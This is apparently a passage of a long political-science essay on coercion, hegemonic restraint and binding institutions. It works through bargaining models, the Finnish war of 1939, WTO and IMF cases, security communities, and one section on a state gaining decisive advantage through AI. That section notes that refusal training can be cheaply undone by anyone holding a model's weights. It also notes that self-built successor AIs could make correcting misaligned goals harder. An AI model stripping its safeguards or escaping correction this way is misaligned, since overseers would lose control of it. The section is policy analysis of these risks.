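The model in Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* adds another reason, which is that strong states can risk having a demand refused. Suppose a state demands part of a territory worth 1, and refusal means war. The state would win with a probability of 0.6, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.2. It doesn't know whether the target is tough or weak. Fighting would reduce a tough target's payoff by 0.05 and a weak one's by 0.1. Either kind would give up 0.65, but only a weak one would give up 0.70. The state does better on average by demanding 0.70 instead of 0.65 if the chance that the target is tough is below one in six.

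Now suppose the challenger is stronger and would win with a probability of 0.7. Its own cost falls to 0.1, and the target's costs double. The safe demand rises to 0.80 and the risky one to 0.90. The risky demand is now the better choice if the chance of a tough target is below one in three. The stronger state gets more on average, but it also provokes more refusals.

A weak target resists more when another dispute is possible, because resisting now can make it look tough and reduce the next demand. If the expected value of a later dispute is half that of the present one, a weak target facing the stronger challenger will give up only 0.85. It would give up 0.90 if it were sure there would be no later dispute, so the challenger loses 0.05 because it can't make a believable promise that there won't be one.

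Sechser's main case is Finland in 1939. To protect Leningrad from a German attack, Stalin demanded a naval base at Hanko, several islands and a change to the border near the city. The Finns refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The war lasted more than three months and killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded. Still, the Finns had reason to doubt he would have stopped at his original demands. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

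*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) compiles 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force. Sechser reports in the chapter on bargaining that states with an advantage in nuclear weapons tended to fail more often. But the collection leaves out unspoken threats, as well as any concessions a very strong state may get without threatening anyone, so the failure rate probably understates how useful strength is.

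Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, propose a simpler reason for refusal. The target may expect the strong state to make further demands even if it complies, and so see nothing to gain by giving in. Power makes a threat easier to believe but makes the accompanying assurance ("comply and we will leave you alone") harder to believe. Cebul and his coauthors asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China, varying China's power and its record of restraint. Respondents were more inclined to give in when both the threat and the assurance were credible. They found China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible when it was more powerful, and they found its assurances more credible when it had a record of restraint.

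The survey's respondents were ordinary citizens imagining a crisis, so the survey is weak evidence of how a cabinet would act in a real one. Evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. Cebul and colleagues report that Sechser found in 2016 that targets resisted more when the challenger was nearby, had been aggressive towards them before or could project power more easily. He acknowledged that his data could not prove that doubts about assurances were the reason.

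The size of the demand matters as well. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a study of thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, attributes many failures to demands that would have endangered the target's survival. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and received them before he dismantled his nuclear programme. About eight years later, in 2011, the United States joined a military intervention against his regime. Other governments facing the same demand could reasonably conclude that such an assurance would not last.

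### When a wide gap helps

Ikenberry expects a wide gap in power to make a bargain easier, because the leader has more to offer and weaker states have more to fear if there is no bargain. Sechser and Cebul give reasons to expect a wide gap to make a bargain harder. The answer depends largely on whether the gap is shrinking or growing.

In Ikenberry's account, the leader is at its peak and expects the other states to recover. Like the declining state in the port example, which would win with a probability of 0.8 now and 0.2 later, it is tempted to use its strength while it has it. It can resist if it is sure of getting a share of 0.4 later, and the recovering states use binding institutions to promise it that share. The leader has to promise restraint too, but its partners need that promise to hold only until they are strong enough to protect themselves.

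A leader that is still gaining power has the harder task because it must persuade others to give up their best chance of resisting in return for a promise it will be more tempted to break every year. The most dangerous time is before the shift in power, while others can still resist it. Once their chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, they have little reason to fight, which may be part of why no other major power went to war with the United States in the 1990s.

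What the stronger state asks for also matters. In 1948 the United States was offering Western Europe money and protection, and a government that came to distrust it could stop cooperating. Stalin wanted territory that Finland would have needed to defend itself if he broke his word. A wide power gap helps a leader that has something to give and still needs partners, but it makes a demand for the other side's defences harder to accept.

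### A state that expects a decisive advantage from AI

The gap in power between countries could become extreme if one developed AI far ahead of the others. Several American companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work. Patell and Guest consider what might happen if other governments came to believe that such systems would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against all rivals indefinitely. They call it "trampling" when a country uses such an advantage to threaten another's survival.

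A rival that expects to be overpowered is in the position of the declining state. It can still do serious damage, and it might attack American data centres or go to war before it loses that ability. It may also hold the US government responsible for whatever American companies build. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A promise from Washington that left out the companies would therefore reassure few people in Beijing.

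Patell and Guest identify two problems with any such promise. One, the power shift problem, is that a state's conduct and incentives today may be a poor guide to what it will do once it is much stronger. For example, a $100 billion penalty might deter the United States now but mean little after AI had multiplied the size of its economy.

The type shift problem is that a restrained state may become an aggressive one. Let q be the chance of this happening, c the cost to the rival of a preventive war, and V what the rival would lose by being trampled. Even if the state is certainly restrained today, the rival should hold off only if:

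q ≤ c/V

If the rival would lose 20 from a war (c) and 100 from being trampled (V), it should tolerate up to a one-in-five risk of being trampled. Nuclear weapons raise c, so they should make a rival more patient. But a government that expects to lose its country may put V very high.

### Why spending money today proves little

Costly signals usually work because an honest state will sacrifice more than a dishonest one to be believed. A coming decisive advantage can reverse this. Suppose the leading state would lose 20 in a war, and an aggressive state would gain 50 by dominating its rival. A restrained state would then sacrifice up to 20 to convince the rival not to attack, but an aggressive state would sacrifice up to 70, because being trusted would save it from a war and let it gain the 50 later.

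An aggressive state will therefore copy any spending that a restrained one can afford. This rules out sunk costs and instalment costs as ways to distinguish the two, because a state pays both whatever it does later. Kydd's trial could distinguish them because an expansionist had to pass up an immediate chance to exploit its partner. A state still waiting for its advantage does not yet have that chance.

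The result assumes that both types would lose the same amount from a war. A restrained state might lose much more, perhaps because it cared about deaths on the other side. If it would lose 80 from a war, it could give up 75 to prove its intentions, and an aggressive state would not copy it. But its rival would have to know fairly accurately how much each type would lose, which would be hard for a foreign intelligence service to estimate.

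A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word is more promising. If trampling were certain to bring a penalty of more than 50, even an aggressive state would hold back, and its rivals would not need to know its type. But it is hard to find someone to impose the penalty. Voters may forgive a president who breaks a promise to an enemy, and Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care whether foreign governments cooperated with it.

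### Putting something out of reach

One way around this is to give someone else the power to impose a penalty, and to do so in advance. In an escrow, a third party holds valuable property and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. The United States could, for example, place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Chips work better than cash because the United States could use them while they stayed in escrow, so they wouldn't need a return date that it could wait for before attacking.

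It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. They would have to be worth more than the gains from dominating the world, and a politically acceptable number might fall far short of that. A state with a decisive advantage might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the attacker would have to overpower the host and the rival at once. This threat would help only if the host noticed the attack in time and dared to act.

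A foreclosure guarantee goes further and makes trampling very difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for trampling, or that refuse to use them even when their operators order it. If rivals were sure of this, they would not need to fear the systems. But nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and someone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can often undo its refusal training at little cost.

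Rivals would also have to confirm that no secret systems existed, which might mean tracking large numbers of chips across the United States. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could make a scientific discovery that people then used to design them. An AI may also help build its successor, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. That could make it harder for developers to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

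A more modest step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave. The United States has already accepted this principle in the UN Charter. Such a clause would be a useful signal even if the government could get around it, and more useful if removing it required a public process. But rivals would still have to trust a clause that Americans wrote and could delete.

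Congress could also demand a larger role in decisions to attack, but the details would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might last only a few hours and involve no soldiers, so the bill would not cover it.

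Some of the more speculative ideas rely on machines to enforce the promise. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. Another device would shut down military data centres automatically if it detected an American first strike. Both would give every side an incentive to fool the sensors, and a false alarm could leave the United States undefended. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

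### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

These remedies look weakest when a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it, but in practice the rival would be guessing. Suppose it sees a 0.5 chance that such an advantage is possible, a 0.6 chance that the United States would then get it, and a 0.8 chance that the United States would use it to trample others. The overall risk is 0.24, slightly above the 0.2 that the rival could tolerate in the earlier example. If a few imperfect measures lowered the last figure from 0.8 to 0.6, the risk would fall to 0.18 and the rival would hold off. If the rival were certain of the first two, the last figure would have to fall to 0.2.

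This supports Patell and Guest's conclusion that reassurance is much more feasible under realistic uncertainty. The promise also may not have to last forever, because the rival might expect to catch up. But a reassuring measure can also make the rival think the other side is closer to gaining a dangerous capability. If the Pentagon suddenly announced strict rules for AI-designed superweapons, foreign governments might conclude that it was about to have some.

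There are good reasons to doubt that a decisive advantage is attainable. To gain one over a nuclear power, the leading state would have to be confident that it could reduce retaliation to a level it could bear. A handful of surviving submarines could destroy several cities, so the leading state would have to find nearly all of them and the mobile missiles on land at the same time.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a February 2026 essay for the research organisation RAND, bases a case for mutual restraint on similar doubts. He expects very capable AI to emerge in many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant design takes years to test and manufacture. There would then be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

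In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would know when to strike, because AI progress has no obvious threshold and spies would see only part of it. Each side would watch the other anxiously and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

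Mazarr would have the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would have the United States avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. He admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so the United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure harder to disable. If both countries took these precautions, each would have less to fear from a broken promise. In the port example, this amounts to keeping the declining state's chance of winning at 0.6 or above, so it never needs the promise of 0.4.

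His forecast of gradual progress may be wrong, and he concedes that even if it is right, leaders who expect a sudden leap might act on that belief. Gradual change also reduces the risk of war more than it reduces the danger to the weaker side. A country that loses a little ground each year may never see enough reason to fight in any one year, and could end up as dependent on its rival's goodwill as if it had lost all that ground at once.

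## Whether the institutions restrain the strongest member or entrench it

The United States designed most of the institutions that Ikenberry credits with restraining it, and it had little reason to accept any that could stop it from doing something it badly wanted to do. Schweller built his 2001 review of *After Victory* around this difficulty, writing that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". An institution that a strong state controls can bind only other states, and one that it does not control lacks the power to bind it. Jervis, Nau and Schweller argue over this claim in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters.

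A harsher criticism is that the institutions are effective but serve the leader. Entrenchment means using rules and institutions to preserve an advantage after the power that created it has declined. On this view, the leader's apparent restraint was a way to stay dominant with less effort.

### Why binding may fail when the stakes are high

In "A Flawed Framework" (2019), Glaser sides with Schweller. A powerful state that breaks an agreement may damage its reputation and weaken a norm it finds useful. The prospect of that harm will stop it when it has little to gain but not when it has a great deal to gain, especially since the gains come now and most of the harm comes later.

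Suppose a hegemon that breaks a treaty loses cooperation worth 5 units. It keeps the treaty when breaking it would gain 3 units, and breaks it when the gain would be 20. The treaty then protects weaker states from small abuses, but not from the large ones they feared most when they signed.

Glaser's best evidence concerns West Germany. After the Second World War, some American officials, including Kennan, favoured a purely European security institution. Britain and France opposed this because they feared that West Germany would recover, rearm and become too strong for such an institution to hold. They wanted American power in Europe as well. Glaser asks why Europeans who did not trust an institution to bind Germany would have trusted one to bind the far stronger United States.

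He answers that they didn't need to. They believed the United States had little interest in exploiting them, because it was a democracy and had long been reluctant to involve itself in European security. Even a state that sees serious risks in an alliance may join because its other options are worse.

The German case shows that Western Europe did not rely on institutions alone, but the Europeans also wanted more than American good intentions. They asked for a treaty, and later for joint commands that included American troops, which would have been wasted effort if they thought institutions added nothing.

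### Restraint by degrees

Ikenberry replies that restraint is a matter of degree. His *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (2003) arranges institutions by how tightly they bind. In the loosest, such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, governments only consult. The World Trade Organization and similar bodies impose formal obligations, but escape clauses, weighted votes and vetoes soften many such obligations. The European Union binds most tightly, because its members hand over some of their sovereign powers.

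He also concedes that the actual restraints on American policy after 1945 were "minimal", since open trade and convertible currencies suited the United States anyway, and it kept the right to use force on its own outside Europe. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry had already said that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. It bound itself least in East Asia, where it was more dominant and wanted less from its partners.

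This position is reasonable but much more modest than the claim that the order had constitutional characteristics. It also suggests that the leader accepts restraint in proportion to what it needs from others, in which case that need may explain most of the restraint.

Robert Jervis offers a different defence in the 2002 letters. He agrees that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules, but he thinks institutions can affect what those leaders want and can do long before they decide. West Germany, for example, never built nuclear weapons, so later chancellors had none to use. Jervis gives much of the credit to NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, which met many of the country's needs for security and status.

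He finds a similar effect in Moscow. In December 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet leadership's chief ideologue, argued against invading Poland, saying the Soviet Union had done too much work for peace to change its position now. A politician may give a respectable reason for a decision he made on other grounds, so one remark proves little. But Suslov was speaking in a closed meeting, where he had less need to sound peaceful.

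Jervis admits that Schweller is more convincing than Ikenberry about the United States, whose power and isolation let it resist much of the institutions' influence. Schweller objects that Jervis's argument is very hard to disprove, because Jervis can respond to any broken rule by saying that more rules would have been broken without the institution.

### The steel tariffs of 2002 and 2003

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on several kinds of imported steel, intended to last three years. The European Union and seven other WTO members complained. On 10 November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld an earlier ruling that the tariffs broke trade rules (Patterson 2003, *WTO Rules Against US Safeguard Measures on Steel*). Bush ended them on 4 December, six days before WTO members formally adopted the ruling, according to the European Commission's record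 of the case.

By then the Europeans had prepared retaliation. SteelOrbis' *WTO issues final ruling on steel dispute over US safeguard measures* (2003) put the planned sanctions, expected in December, at $2.2 billion. The targeted goods included citrus fruit from Florida, the state that had decided the previous presidential election.

Bush said that the tariffs had achieved their purpose and that economic conditions had changed. He also had fairly little to lose by lifting them. American firms that bought steel wanted them removed, and the US International Trade Commission had concluded in September that their benefit to the steel industry and their harm to the wider economy were both limited (Scoop, *U.S. Disagrees With WTO On Steel Duties*, 2003).

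The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered more than respect for the law, but the threat also depended on WTO rules. Members normally have to wait three years before they retaliate against a lawful emergency tariff of this kind. The ruling that these tariffs were unlawful removed the wait and let the Europeans retaliate without appearing to start a trade war. Everyone could use the rules to judge when retaliation was justified, but it was the size of Europe's market that made retaliation harmful.

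A dispute between the United States and a much weaker country helps to show whether institutions restrain the strongest member or entrench it. Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, challenged American restrictions on online gambling and won at the WTO's Appellate Body in 2005. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Higher tariffs on American goods would have raised prices for Antiguans with little effect on the United States, which kept its restrictions. The favourable ruling was worth far less to Antigua than it would have been to a country that could retaliate effectively.

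The rules gave even the Europeans only partial protection. The tariffs lasted more than twenty months, and the United States paid nothing for that period because WTO remedies apply only to the future.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and early in 1984 the CIA helped mine the country's harbours. Nicaragua prepared to sue at the International Court of Justice, whose jurisdiction the United States had accepted in 1946. On 6 April, three days before Nicaragua filed its case, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that for the next two years this acceptance would not cover disputes with Central American states.

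In its 1946 declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the United States had promised six months' notice before ending its acceptance. The Court held it to that promise in November 1984 and took the case. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985 and in October gave notice that it was withdrawing its acceptance. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contras and mining the harbours, and that it owed Nicaragua reparations.

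The United States paid nothing and vetoed Security Council resolutions that called on it to comply. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the Contras. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

Ikenberry himself cites the case as an example of the United States abandoning a rule that did not suit it. The notice period had legal effect, because it gave the Court jurisdiction, but it did not restrain the United States. Nicaragua could not retaliate, and only the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, could enforce the judgment.

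Congress had more effect than the Court. In April 1984 the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12, and that autumn Congress cut off military aid to the Contras for a time. The administration could defy the Court openly, but it had to get round the aid ban in secret, and it suffered a major scandal when the scheme came out.

### Iraq and the option of acting alone

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The United States, Britain and Spain later sought a resolution that would clearly authorise war, but they could not get the nine votes they needed, and France threatened a veto. Bush had said, "When it comes to our security, we really don't need anybody's permission." The three countries abandoned the resolution, and the invasion began in March 2003.

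Erik Voeten's 2001 article "Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action" explains why a Security Council veto might still have some effect on a superpower. It starts from the fact that the United States can act without the Council if negotiations fail, which is its outside option. The other members therefore have to compare a proposed resolution with what the United States would do alone, not just with doing nothing.

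A simplified example shows how much the option of acting alone changes the outcome. Suppose military action can range from 0 (none) to 10 (a full invasion). The United States wants 10 and France wants 2, and each loses one unit for every step away from its preferred level. If the United States could act only through the Council, France would veto anything above 4, since it would rather have no action. Now suppose the United States can invade alone but loses 3 extra units by doing so. It will accept any resolution of 7 or more, and France will prefer anything below 10 to a full invasion, so the two can agree on a level between 7 and 10.

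In this example, the veto is worth at most the 3 units that the United States would lose by acting without the Council's approval. If it would lose only 1 unit, France could get the level down to 9 at best. A superpower has little reason to compromise if it loses little by acting alone, but it may have to concede a lot if it needs bases, money or allied troops.

In the war against Iraq in 1991, which the UN Security Council had authorised, other countries paid more than $50 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost. In 2003, without the Council's approval, the United States paid for most of the war itself, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory. These differences had several causes, but they suggest that approval was worth having. Washington spent months seeking it before going to war anyway. The Council affected the war's timing and cost, but the United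 States still did what its leaders had decided to do.

Deudney and Ikenberry (2017) blame the Iraq War on the pursuit of American primacy rather than on liberal ideas about international order. This may clear liberalism of responsibility, but it does not help the theory of binding, because an institution that restrains a hegemon only until its leaders decide to pursue primacy gives weaker states little protection in the cases Glaser worries about.

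### How a leader can override the rules without breaking them

A state may also get its way inside an institution without openly defying it. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international organisations run on two sets of rules. The formal rules give weaker members a voice and govern ordinary business. Informal understandings let the leading state take over when it considers its vital interests at stake. The other members accept this because they would rather have the leader in the organisation than out of it. As the leading state, the United States tries not to intervene too often, because the organisation would lose its value if everyone saw it as an American agency.

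Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble and sets conditions on the loans. He finds that the Fund was usually quite independent, but that countries important to the United States tended to get easier terms, particularly when they were in serious trouble.

The Mexican crisis of 1995 fits this account. Congress resisted President Clinton's request for $40 billion in loan guarantees, so on 31 January he dropped it and assembled a package from other sources. The next day the International Monetary Fund approved $17.8 billion for Mexico, its largest loan until then. Several European members of its board abstained because they had had almost no time to consider it. American officials secured the loan through urgency, money and their position as the Fund's largest shareholder, although no formal rule gave the United States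 the power to grant it.

The United States has more influence over the International Monetary Fund than the Fund's rules alone suggest, but less than cases like Mexico suggest, because most borrowers never receive that kind of attention from Washington.

### How joining can be voluntary and still leave a state worse off

Ikenberry and Lundestad both treat weaker states' willingness to join as evidence that they accepted American leadership. Glaser, citing Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000), warns that joining an order does not show that a state prefers it to other possible orders. Gruber uses the term "go-it-alone power" for the ability of some states to set up an institution without the others and so remove the situation the others liked best.

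Suppose a large country, A, and two smaller ones, B and C, trade on equal terms. A and B can form a trade bloc that draws business away from C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B form a bloc without C | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| All three join the bloc | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Once the bloc exists, C gains 2 by joining, so it applies. Nobody has threatened it, and its ministers can truthfully tell voters that membership is better than staying out. Even so, C ends up with 8, compared with 10 before the bloc formed. It would have kept the old arrangement, but it had no veto over A and B forming the bloc.

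The bloc creates enough wealth to compensate C, since the three countries together now have 36 units, up from 30. But A and B have no need to share it. A can do even better if it is free to choose either small country as its first partner. B may then accept anything above 6, because it expects C to take its place if it refuses. B and C could protect themselves by both refusing, but each would have to trust the other to hold out.

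One of Gruber's own cases is Mexico, which sought a free trade agreement with the United States in 1990, after Canada had signed one. He argues that Mexican leaders feared losing trade and investment to Canada, and that they would have preferred that neither country have such a deal. This is hard to establish, because President Carlos Salinas was also opening the Mexican economy for his own reasons and wanted an agreement that would make his reforms hard to reverse.

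The creation of the WTO is a clearer example. The United States and the European Community joined it in 1995 and withdrew from the older trade agreement it replaced. A developing country that wanted to keep its guaranteed access to their markets had to accept the whole package, including patent rules that many such countries had opposed. Those rules entrenched an American advantage, but the WTO also limited American freedom when it ruled against the United States on steel in 2003.

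### Excluding rivals and keeping a veto

In *Orders of Exclusion* (2020), Kyle Lascurettes argues that great powers usually write new rules to weaken or isolate whichever power or movement they find most threatening, and that they show restraint towards the states they need on their side. He reads the Western order of the late 1940s as an attempt to shut out the Soviet Union. The Marshall Plan fits this reading, because American planners expected Moscow to refuse a programme in which governments opened their economic plans to one another.

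If Lascurettes is right, the Soviet threat explains much of the consideration the United States showed its allies. His account explains less well why the United States kept its alliances and helped create new trade institutions in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union was gone. Supporters of binding can point to those years, though perhaps the United States simply found the old arrangements profitable. Either way, outsiders can infer little about their own treatment from restraint towards members. Glaser similarly notes that the theory of binding hardly addresses relations with states like the Soviet Union, which never joined.

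Entrenchment is easier to measure in the International Monetary Fund's voting rules. Each member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the amount it pays into the Fund. The United States began with about a third of the votes and now has about 16.5 per cent. Ordinary decisions, including most decisions on loans, need only a simple majority, so the United States can lose. But changes to the quotas and amendments to the Fund's charter need 85 per cent, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block them alone.

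In the 1970s, as the American share of the votes fell towards 20 per cent, members raised the threshold for many important decisions from 80 to 85 per cent of the votes. The United States accepted a smaller share and kept its veto.

In December 2010 the International Monetary Fund agreed to shift about 6 per cent of its quotas to emerging economies. The reform could not take effect without American consent, and Congress did not approve it for five years. Divided government can make American promises more credible, but in this case it also protected an American privilege. The reform left China with about 6 per cent of the votes, although China already produced about 15 per cent of the world's output. When members agreed in 2023 to raise every quota by half, they left the shares unchanged.

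The United States has also gained control over others through networks that nobody built for that purpose. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observe that global networks tend to develop a few hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect").

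One example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks under European sanctions that the United States had pressed for. It suspended Iranian banks again in 2018 under American pressure, although European governments by then wanted to preserve trade with Iran.

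Banks use SWIFT because other banks use it. Ikenberry thinks increasing returns of this kind make an order durable, and they also make exclusion painful. A network can therefore give its leading state more power over the members as they come to depend on it, even if that state never changes a rule. This power has limits, because each use gives others a reason to look for alternatives. China and Russia have both built their own payment messaging systems, though neither has come close to replacing SWIFT.

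### Better than what?

Defenders of the order can accept most of this, because the leader in Ikenberry's bargain restrains itself to make its advantages last. An order can entrench its leader and still leave its members better off than any other order they could get.

Whether C gains from the trade bloc in the example depends on the comparison. C ends up with 8 units, which is 2 more than it would get outside the bloc, 2 less than it had originally, and 4 less than an equal share of the 36 units the bloc produces. A supporter and a critic of the bloc can therefore disagree about whether C gains while both using correct figures.

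The defence of binding institutions is strong for Western Europe after 1945, because the United States took away nothing the Europeans could have kept. China also became far richer after it joined the WTO in 2001, under rules it had played almost no part in writing.

The defence is weaker where the leader itself removed the better alternatives. Poor countries were probably better off in the WTO than out of it in 1995, but the United States and the European Community had just made sure that staying out would hurt them. When a hegemon helps decide what happens to countries that refuse its terms, a country's acceptance is poor evidence that it was treated well.

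### What would count as evidence of real limits

The United States was party to roughly 150 multilateral treaties in 1950 and nearly 600 in 2000, according to Ikenberry, but the increase doesn't show that treaties restrain it, because a state can sign hundreds that require only what it already does. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments keep most of their agreements partly because they avoid the ones they would want to break. Compliance is evidence of restraint when a government had a good reason to break the rule and the injured party could do little about it. If the United States had lifted its gambling restrictions for Antigua, that would have been better evidence of a binding rule than the end of the steel tariffs.

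Restraint that works early is hard to see, because a president who never considers breaking a rule doesn't cause a dispute. Historians can look for it in records of how officials made decisions. An agreement is probably affecting officials' choices if they repeatedly drop an advantageous option because it would violate the agreement, even though no ally could punish them, but probably not if they ask only how to justify what they have already decided.

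If an institution really limits its leader, the leader's privileges should shrink when its share of world output falls. At the International Monetary Fund, the American share of the vote fell by about half but the veto stayed, which looks more like disguised control. How easily members can leave is also evidence. France left NATO's military command in 1966 and remained safe and prosperous, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the alliance was a trap. An Iranian bank, or a European bank that wants to trade with Iran, has no comparable way out of the dollar system.

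Schweller proposes a test over a longer period in his reply in Jervis and colleagues. If institutions gradually change what states want, members should break the rules less often over time, even as the hegemon loses relative power. If they break the rules more often as it declines, its power was probably holding the order together. The test should also count the hegemon's own conduct, since American departures from institutions after 2016 are at least as relevant as anything the weaker members have done. It should give more weight to a few breaches on matters of war and survival than to a long record of compliance on tariffs.

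## Shared identity and norms as sources of restraint

Canada could not stop an American invasion, yet for most of the past century few Canadians have worried much about one. Theorists of binding would attribute this to what the United States would lose by attacking. Constructivists think a strong state may also leave a weak one alone because its officials see the weaker country as one of their own and so never consider using force against it.

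The organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen describe two ways of deciding. People following a logic of consequences compare the results they expect, while people following a logic of appropriateness ask what someone in their position ought to do. Calculated restraint comes from the logic of consequences. Internalised restraint, whose counterpart in an AI would be alignment, comes from the logic of appropriateness. A weak state has good reason to prefer that a stronger state's restraint be internalised, because it should then last even if the stronger state's incentives change.

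### Security communities

In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his coauthors studied groups of people who had come to dependably expect that they would settle their disputes without force. They called such a group a security community. Its members may still quarrel a great deal.

An amalgamated security community, such as the United States, has a common government. In a pluralistic one, such as Norway and Sweden, the governments stay separate. Deutsch found pluralistic communities easier to create and to keep. A common government gives its members something new to fight over, as it did in the American Civil War. Separate governments mainly need compatible political values and the habit of responding to one another's needs, and they must know each other well enough to predict each other's actions.

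Deutsch also found that these communities tended to form around a strong core, the reverse of what balance-of-power theory would lead one to expect.

Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett revived the idea in *Security Communities* (1998) and divided the growth of a pluralistic community into three stages. In the nascent stage, governments start to cooperate for reasons such as a common enemy or the hope of trade, but still check on each other. In the ascendant stage, contacts multiply, armed forces begin to plan together, and officials come to trust their counterparts. By the mature stage, officials find it hard to imagine war with another member. Adler and Barnett look for signs such as unfortified borders and military plans that no longer treat other members as possible enemies. They also allow that a community can break down.

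The signs can conflict. In 1930 the United States adopted a plan for war with the British Empire that included invading Canada, although the two countries had an undefended border and had been at peace for over a century. Officers draw up plans for many unlikely wars, so the plan is weak evidence that anyone intended to use it. But it does suggest that officials in one office can still consider using force long after most of the government has stopped thinking about it.

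### How a hegemon changes what foreign leaders believe

Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan's "Socialization and Hegemonic Power" (1990) describes three ways that leaders of weaker states come to accept a hegemon's norms as their own. The hegemon can win them over through persuasion alone. It can use rewards and threats to get a government to adopt a policy, which its leaders later come to believe in. It can also rebuild the country's institutions, as the United States did in occupied Germany and Japan.

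They found that persuasion rarely worked alone. Socialisation was most likely after a war or a political crisis, when old elites had lost their standing and new ones were looking for ideas. It also depended more on elites than on the general public. Wilson, for instance, drew enormous crowds in Europe in 1918 and 1919 but failed to convert the leaders he had to bargain with.

This theory is better at explaining why the weak acquiesce than why the strong hold back, because it mostly describes changes in the weaker side's beliefs. Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Cooperation among Democracies* addresses the hegemon's side, arguing that American officials who saw their allies as part of a community felt obliged to consult them. On his reading, Eisenhower treated Britain and France so harshly over Suez partly because they had broken that obligation first by deceiving him.

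### Why the United States built NATO in Europe and separate alliances in Asia

If identity restrains a hegemon, the hegemon should treat people it sees as its own differently from other people. Hemmer and Katzenstein (2002) test this in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* by comparing NATO with the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), which the United States and seven other countries founded in 1954.

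SEATO's members promised each other less than NATO's did, since their treaty called an attack on one of them only a threat to peace and safety. SEATO had no unified command, and in 1962 the United States told Thailand that American action under the treaty did not require the other members' agreement. American diplomats tried to avoid the name SEATO because it sounded too much like NATO. Elsewhere in Asia, the United States made separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, an arrangement known as hub and spokes.

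According to Hemmer and Katzenstein, American policymakers saw Europeans as relatively equal members of a shared community and Asians as alien and in important ways inferior. Besides identity, their explanation includes the great-power status of the European allies and the different threats in the two regions.

Hemmer and Katzenstein also consider a simpler explanation, that Washington wanted to keep control. A Defense Department official of the time warned that a "NATO pattern" in Asia could reduce American military freedom of action. But the United States accepted the same limit in Europe. A realist could reply that the Europeans had more to offer in return. Hemmer and Katzenstein grant part of this, but argue that in the early Cold War both regions were so far behind the United States that the difference between them probably mattered little.

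Victor Cha improved the control argument in "Powerplay" (2010). South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to unify Korea by force, and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan wanted to retake mainland China. Either could have dragged the United States into a war. In June 1953 Rhee released about 27,000 prisoners of war to wreck the armistice talks. Cha argues that Washington could restrain both leaders through separate alliances because each depended on the United States alone and had no other allies to side with. American commanders kept operational control of South Korea's army, and Chiang agreed not to attack the mainland without American consent.

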